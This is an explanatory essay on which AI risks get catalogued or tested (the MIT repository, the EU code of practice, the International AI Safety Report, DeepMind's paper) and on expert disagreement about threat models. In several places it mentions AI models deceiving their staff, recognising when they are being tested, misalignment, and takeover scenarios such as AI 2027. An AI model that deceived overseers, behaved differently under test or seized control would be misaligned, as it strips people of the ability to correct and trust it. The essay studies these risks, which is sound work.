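Researchers have published well over a thousand descriptions of AI risks, but regulators and AI companies require tests for only a handful. The harms they mostly leave out include power concentration, falling wages and discrimination.

### More than 1,700 risks

The AI Risk Repository is a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, mostly academic papers and preprints with some reports, and sorted the risks into 24 categories. On average, a document covers only eight of these categories.

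The team wanted broad classifications, so it left out documents about a single kind of risk, country or industry, and anything not in English. These limits make sense for a catalogue of lists, but they exclude most full threat models. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and *The Intelligence Curse* each follow one kind of risk, so neither would qualify, although the first version of China's framework did qualify.

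The database has grown from about 770 risks in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). In the April 2025 version, which covered 65 documents, some of the categories appeared this often:

| Category | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 48% |
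| Power centralisation | 41% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% |
| Governance failure | 30% |
| Competition between developers or states | 21% |

The current version has nine more documents, which can't have changed these figures much. Power centralisation, for example, should now be between 36 and 49 percent. The broad domain that contains misaligned goals and the one that contains the economic and political harms each appear in more than three quarters of the 74 documents.

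These counts don't measure importance. Slattery and colleagues point out that the database doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. The counts also depend on who publishes a lot, and three of the 65 documents have the same first author. When 272 AI experts rated 24 risks very similar to those in the table in late 2025, they put competition among the five likely to do the most severe harm, though only a fifth of the documents mention it. The top five also included power centralisation, but not discrimination, the most often mentioned category in the table.

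The experts' ratings also have problems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, but a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

### What governments write about

Laws and policy proposals have a different emphasis. The MIT researchers and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to rate about 1,000 government documents against the repository's categories (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the documents most often cover security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. Power centralisation is among the five least covered categories, along with environmental harm and the devaluation of human work.

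In the research documents, power centralisation ranked joint seventh of the 24 categories and governance failure eighteenth. Part of the reversal is probably an error, because the language model tended to overstate what documents covered when they used governance vocabulary. For example, it might have counted a bill that merely set up a committee as covering governance failure. The low figure for power is more believable, since a model that overstates coverage is unlikely to have missed many documents about power.

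Most of the documents are American federal proposals, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The MIT team suggests that lawmakers more readily cover risks that fit existing legal concepts. Lawmakers writing a bill about leaked personal data can build on decades of privacy law, but they would have almost no precedent for a bill about a president with an army of obedient machines.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) found a similar gap using a different method. Franklin scored 21 laws, standards and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. These are one person's scores, but they don't depend on a language model.

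### The European Union's four risks

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", usually those trained with a very large amount of computing power. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how to comply, with comments from nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

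In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a second list, whose label they changed from "additional" to "optional" (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, 2025). The second list also included privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse images, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes.

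The change had practical consequences because a developer had to define levels of danger for each compulsory risk, including a level it would not accept. It also had to hire outside assessors, but they needed to check only the risks the developer had selected, so nobody else had to look for discrimination if the developer didn't select it.

The drafters gave legal reasons for the change. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Weak models discriminate too, so on this reading discrimination isn't a systemic risk. The drafters also thought that other laws, including Europe's rules on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with the optional risks. They also argued, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that a developer can't know everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, so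 customers should be responsible for applications that violate rights.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, disputes each of these reasons. The Act's preamble gives harmful bias as an example of systemic risk and describes risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it.

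CDT's reply about other laws is more technical but at least as strong. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in Europe. Under the AI Act, a recruitment firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, for example, has to deal only with risks it can reduce by designing its own tool well, and it can't retrain the model. It may not know what data the model learned from, because the draft code required developers to tell their customers very little about it.

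The objectors included people who had written the law. Laura Caroli had worked on the Act for the European Parliament, and its lead negotiators sent the European Commission a public letter. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed corporate pressure. They cited a remark at a drafting workshop about reducing the burden on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI. The remark doesn't show that this argument decided the matter.

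The final code is a compromise. Gilbert + Tobin reports that the compulsory list of risks still omits fundamental rights, but that developers must also consider risks beyond the list. How much this helps depends on how thoroughly companies look for problems they would prefer not to find.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders asked for at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and CDT cited it as evidence that the code was out of step with international opinion. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped all four subjects to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They left the broader concerns to other bodies, such as the UN's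 scientific panel.

The second edition still covers more than the code's compulsory list. It has chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, as well as on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

More than thirty people wrote it, and several had published their own threat models. David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had written about coups, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described accumulating harms. Kwan Yee Ng came from Concordia AI in Beijing. The senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Even so, power concentration did not get its own chapter.

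Thirty-two countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among them, but the United States was not. The panel gave technical feedback only, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft, as did about thirty research institutes and civil society groups. The reviewers included no churches or trade unions, so organised workers did not formally review what economists and AI researchers wrote about labour.

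| Harm | EU code | Safety Report 2026 | DeepMind's 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Compulsory | Own chapters | Covered as misuse |
| Loss of control to a misaligned system | Compulsory | Own chapter | Covered as misalignment |
| Discrimination | Not compulsory | Dropped since 2025 | Not covered |
| Labour markets | Not compulsory | Own chapter | Not covered |
| Gradual loss of human control | Not compulsory | Partly, under autonomy | Set aside as structural |

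### What Google DeepMind can fix

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks into four groups by what an engineer would do about them. In misuse, a user makes the AI do harm that the developer didn't intend. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know that its actions will do harm, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line that needs repair. The fourth group is structural risks, which changing one person or system would not prevent.

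The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. It excludes mistakes because ordinary testing already works well against them. It excludes structural risks because addressing them often requires new institutions or social norms, which a developer can't easily supply. It also considers only harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, on the grounds that people can't wait to see such harm before acting.

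The four groups leave out an important case, in which the chief executive of an AI company uses its models to seize power, as in Forethought's coup scenario. This isn't misuse or misalignment, which are both defined by harm that the developer doesn't intend. It isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural, because the executive could prevent it by choosing not to act. The paper warns that its groups aren't exhaustive, but a company that omits this case omits itself as a threat, much as China's framework omits the Chinese state.

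### Why do some harms drop out?

The four compulsory European risks look like safety researchers' traditional concerns, and the people who objected most strongly came from human rights work. Ideology may therefore have shaped that list, but it doesn't explain DeepMind's very well. The DeepMind paper set structural risks aside even though two of its authors knew about them. Allan Dafoe had co-written the 2019 essay that introduced the structural perspective, and Sébastien Krier, with Bullock and Hammond, had warned about both tyranny and state failure.

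Bengio's two documents also fit this explanation poorly. He helped to lead the work on both, but only the report covers labour and human autonomy. This is probably because the report is meant to inform governments, which can change tax and employment law, while the code sets out what companies should do.

Ideology may have more influence when people decide what a list is for than when they later choose which risks to include. The declaration governments issued at Bletchley Park mentioned dangers at the frontier of AI as well as fairness, privacy and human rights. Bengio and colleagues chose to focus the 2026 International AI Safety Report on the frontier. That focus left out bias, so nobody had to argue that bias was unimportant.

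Another possible explanation is that companies test for what they can measure before releasing a model. They can ask a model for help with a nerve agent or tell it to break into a practice network, but they can't measure its effect on wages in 2030. Slattery and colleagues found that 62 percent of the risks they catalogued arise after a system is in use and only 13 percent before, so tests before release are bound to miss many of them.

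But how measurable these risks are doesn't explain why the compulsory list includes loss of control and leaves out discrimination. Researchers can measure some discrimination in an unreleased model by giving it the same question in two dialects. Tests for loss of control have become less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

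Whether a risk reaches these lists depends more on whether a company can control it. A developer can refuse to release a model that helps people make weapons, but it can't give workers a share of the profits of every firm that uses AI, or stop its rivals from racing. DeepMind itself gives this reason, and the European drafters gave a version of it when they assigned responsibility for rights violations to the developers' customers.

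Discrimination is again a partial exception, because developers are often the only people able to inspect and clean their training data, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out. The executive's coup is another, because a company could require several people to approve any change to a model's loyalties and let outsiders look for hidden ones. Developers therefore have some control over both harms. Discrimination lost its compulsory status because of a narrow reading of the law, and perhaps also because of worries about competitiveness. The coup is probably missing because few organisations list themselves as a possible threat in their own threat models.

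These explanations call for different remedies. If companies cannot control a risk, as seems to be the case with wages, adding it to their lists would achieve little, and a finance or labour ministry needs its own list. If a company can control a risk but does not want to examine it, outsiders should choose what gets tested.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Some safety engineers make the more basic complaint that AI developers have replaced established methods with looser ones. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry. They compare today's practice with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later developed some of the first formal methods of risk analysis.

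Starr separated the engineer's job of estimating how often a machine will hurt people from a democratic society's job of deciding how much harm to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. A regulator can compare an engineer's estimate with such a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has set limits of this kind for AI, so the industry and AI safety organisations have set their own.

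DeepMind's paper illustrates the problem. DeepMind plans to write "safety cases", an engineering term for structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In one kind, it would argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and in another, that expert attackers failed to get past the model's safeguards. Both are meant to show that risk has been reduced to an adequate level, but the paper has no equivalent of Starr's number. DeepMind acknowledges that researchers can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but need to do more work to connect this with overall risk.

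Starr also distinguished societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people, from individual risk, a single person's chance of dying in a given year. If an AI-assisted epidemic had a one in a thousand chance each year of killing a million people, and bad medical advice from chatbots killed a thousand people every year, one at a time, the expected number of deaths would be the same. The European code's compulsory list and DeepMind's paper both cover such an epidemic but probably not the medical advice. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought autocracies and armies gave too much weight to societal risk, while democracies used a mixture of the two.

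Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism has limits. They are mainly concerned with military AI, and they accuse "AI safety" proponents of using fears about China and extinction to speed up its adoption. That poorly describes the many safety researchers who want a ban on superintelligence. Starr's methods work best for a machine with a known purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks, as Gebru and Torres complain. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that nobody should put such a model in charge of anything critical until somebody has specified its job. That is reasonable for a weapon or a power station but harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for many different tasks.

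People inside the field also accept that its methods are unfinished. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys the field's unsolved problems. Its 29 authors include Peter Slattery, who leads the MIT repository, and four people who helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One of those four, Stephen Casper, also worked on the repository. Because the repository, the report and the survey share contributors, a risk that appears in all three has fewer independent endorsements than it seems.

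## Does background decide the threat model? Tests of the claim

Many of the people who write threat models, and the lists that draw on them, know one another and have similar training, which could suggest that their backgrounds explain what they wrote. This claim means that the same person, with the same evidence but a different education, politics or home country, would have written a different threat model.

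Nobody can test this claim by experiment, but researchers can check its predictions. If background decides the threat model, people from different fields should disagree even when they have the same information, and people with similar backgrounds should mostly agree. Carlsmith and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are already an exception to the second prediction, because they reached very different risk estimates from much the same argument.

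A link between background and belief could also arise in several ways. Training might change what people think, so that a student who spends years on decision theory comes to see AI systems as agents. The belief might come first, so that a student who already fears AI reads *Superintelligence* and applies for a safety fellowship. Or funders might receive applications from people with ten worries and fund the three whose worries they share. All of these would produce safety researchers who worry more than their colleagues, so a survey taken at one moment can't easily separate them. The remedies differ, though, and a new curriculum would do little if the funders' choices were the cause.

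### A survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for a link between what AI experts know about safety research and how much they worry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

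More than three quarters of respondents (78 percent in the abstract, 77 in the results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals favour the same means. In the detailed results, however, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

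People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity had almost no link (0.09) with the view that researchers should be concerned.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be right, but the same figures would appear if people already worried about AI had sought out safety papers and people who found the idea silly had not. The sample also includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried, so even a handful of them could produce much of a correlation this weak. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

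Another of Field's correlations could support the opposite conclusion. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine-learning tool, were more likely to agree that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A sceptic could use this to argue that worried people are the ignorant ones, but that argument would be no better than the first.

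Field also ran an experiment that avoided self-selection by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Because worried people couldn't choose to read a warning, a difference afterwards would have been good evidence that information changes minds, but there was hardly any.

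This is evidence against the hope that one good article can persuade sceptics. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that training shapes beliefs, because five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, reports on a project that gave people far more time. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and everyone else was an expert in a relevant field. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued online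 and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
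| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. Both expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

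Participants then searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5 percent. This doesn't mean worldview explains the other 95 percent, because the institute measured the questions one at a time and didn't know how people would react to several answers together. Even so, most of the disagreement wasn't about the next few years.

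Some of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group looked to the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

Education may be a weak explanation for that last difference, because studying philosophy could lead to either attitude. Field quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on a "philosophy" approach to AI that welcomes thought experiments and an "engineering" approach that starts from existing systems. But a commenter on the institute's results guessed that studying philosophy makes people less trusting of long arguments, because they have seen so many with plausible premises fail to convince anyone. Another commenter thought the difference had nothing to do with education, because sceptics can point out that nothing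 like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would come about, which takes several steps.

The study's recruitment is better evidence for the role of funders. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This means that a funder's acquaintances often represent "the experts" in studies of expert opinion, though it doesn't show that money changed what anyone believed.

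### What newer forecasts add

The 2022 tournament had also failed to bring people's views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both sides held roughly the same views after four months of discussion, even with rewards for sharing good arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results that AI went on to achieve on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

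Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear link with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Readers therefore can't yet use a good short-term record to confirm the experts' fears or to decide whose threat model to trust.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether experts' disciplines shape their forecasts. It regularly asks 339 experts for forecasts about AI, such as how much electricity it will use or how many working hours it will assist. The experts disagree a great deal, and the differences between them make up about half of the total variation in the forecasts. Each person's own uncertainty makes up the rest. But computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists give much the same range of answers, and the differences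 between the groups are small and rarely statistically significant.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim. It also counts against the crude idea that funders determine what forecasters predict, since Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the panel and most of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But these forecasts cover only how AI will develop, which is half of a threat model. An economist and a computer scientist could both expect AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, and the economist could still write about wages while the computer scientist writes about hacking.

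Experts from different disciplines can also agree and all be surprised. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter of the panel put the chance below 30 percent. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

Events may change minds more than arguments do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends following the same experts over time, which may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In spring 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters was asked again, after first answering the previous summer, how much AI would matter by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's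 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, although no one had organised a debate between them. However, most individuals moved by less than a point, and the scale measures AI's importance rather than its danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest figures on danger. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters, giving a 70 percent chance, compared with the experts' 62 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at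 least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress is compatible with the adversarial collaboration, where progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. A fact can make both sides more concerned without narrowing their disagreement, if it raises their concern by the same amount.

### Normal technology or superintelligence by 2027?

One of the panel's authors, Arvind Narayanan, had already published a well-known account of why AI's effects will be slow. He and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. That month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a small committee gains control of AI.

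Both groups knew how quickly models were improving, but they disagreed mainly about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. They expect the last to take decades. Factory owners had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and banks will be slower still, since mistakes there are dangerous. On this view, people will have time to respond to accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and governments should concentrate on making society resilient.

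In *AI 2027*, the first important user of AI is the company that makes it. Its models take over programming and then AI research, producing better models that do better research. This can happen before other organizations, such as hospitals, rewrite their procedures to use AI. The company already has models that can deceive its staff by the time the rest of the economy has to adapt.

The two models therefore differ over whether AI can get around the usual obstacles by improving itself first. Professional training explains this difference rather poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but they took their main argument from economic history. Kokotajlo's co-authors include a forecasting specialist and a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog.

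Later in 2025, members of both groups published a list of points on which they agreed. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology for now, but that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that such AI might not arrive this decade, that alignment was unsolved, that nobody should put AI in charge of critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they are building. So people with very different forecasts could still support many of the same policies.

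AI capabilities in 2026 fit *AI 2027* better. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. In May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person just over three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected models to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In November METR reported that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It had also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research, the step *AI 2027* depends on.

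Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that capabilities could improve quickly, and the economy has so far behaved more as they expected. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large".

Some events fit both accounts. Anthropic at first held Mythos back voluntarily, and in June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's later models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as the friction that slows every risky technology, while Kokotajlo would see the most powerful AI staying in very few hands. A better test would be whether AI companies' own research speeds up sharply while the rest of the economy changes slowly, because only *AI 2027* predicts that.

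### Are there really camps?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe three "imaginaries" of AI risk, meaning shared visions of what technology will do to society. They chose one text for each: *The Problem* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. MIRI calls for a halt to developing superintelligence, Andreessen wants to build faster, and DAIR wants marginalised communities to have a say in what gets built, including the right to refuse it.

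Oldenburg and Papyshev use one manifesto to represent each of three camps, so the camps were bound to look distinct. They also leave professional background, politics and geography to future research, so their comparison can't show where the three visions came from. They argue that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That seems unfair, since a doctor who warns that a patient will die without surgery isn't a fatalist.

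Torres groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen because they share intellectual ancestors, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev separate Yudkowsky's institute from Andreessen because the two want different things done. Anyone trying to show that background explains threat models could get different answers depending on which grouping they use.

Interviews show much more variety inside the safety camp. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research organisation FAR AI, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, said that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, and thought AI would seize power only if a person told it to.

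Gillian Hadfield's answer fits her training as a legal scholar. She worried that AI systems which don't reliably follow social and legal rules could destroy trust in banks and courts, much as a rumour can start a run on a bank. People might then withdraw from the economy and grow their own food. But Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, gave an answer that doesn't fit her training. She put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5 percent. Her reason was that labour currently limits how poor most people can become, which is close to what the unions argue.

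The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the numbers don't measure how common each view is. Still, some interviewees work in AI safety without holding its best-known threat model.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, make the same objection to the split between safety and ethics. They treat the two camps as stereotypes and point out that some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously, while others on both sides dismiss it. They still think there are real differences, above all over how likely AI is to escape control. They also accept that background and relative privilege may partly explain why some people prioritize future generations and others prioritize people who are already badly off.

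Field sorted the survey's answers into two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs go together, but only loosely. For instance, the correlation between thinking that artificial general intelligence is too distant to worry about and thinking that its risks are overstated was 0.33.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found a good deal of common ground in the research, with papers in both fields raising concerns about opaque systems, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance. The camps seem to be distinct social groups, since their specialists seldom write papers together, but their beliefs seem much less distinct. It is therefore risky to infer somebody's threat model from the community they belong to.

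### Whose politics?

If the safety community has a blind spot, an obvious remedy is to study the subject it has neglected. Richard Ngo, who proposed the idea of a "misaligned coalition", called for this in a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 American election. He said the movement had grown from a group that thought about the future into one that influences governments, and could now do serious damage by accident. He compared it with environmentalism, which he thought had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He wanted the community to think much harder about politics and history to avoid similar mistakes.

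Ngo then proposed his own model and invited corrections. He argued that technology is greatly increasing the rewards for talent, so that one founder or engineer can affect billions of people, while growing bureaucracy stops people from getting things done. He used these two trends to explain the split between people who fear small groups with dangerous technology and people who fear central control. Ngo said he leaned towards the second group, and had just posted his reasons for thinking a Republican victory would probably be better.

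Some readers of the transcript raised objections. Ngo had blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth, citing a chart that showed the American economy growing by 55 percent between 2000 and 2022 and the European Union's by 35 percent. One reader pointed out that America's population had grown by about 20 percent in that time and the EU's by about 5 percent. Both economies therefore grew by about 29 percent per person, so these figures show almost no gap that regulation could explain. Another reader doubted that fear of concentrated power belongs mainly to the right, since the American left has been campaigning to break up large technology companies.

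These mistakes don't make Ngo wrong to ask for political thinking. But his model starts from talented people and the officials who get in their way, which is a recognisable political position. A trade unionist would probably have started with the decline in union membership, and Orembo with countries whose courts can't protect people from imported AI. Both would have added politics to AI safety but directed attention to different harms.

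Ngo also planned to offer bounties of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for good answers to questions about the movement's past mistakes. One reader worried that he would end up paying people to tell him what he already believed, and suggested paying only for work that changed the minds of people who disagreed with him.
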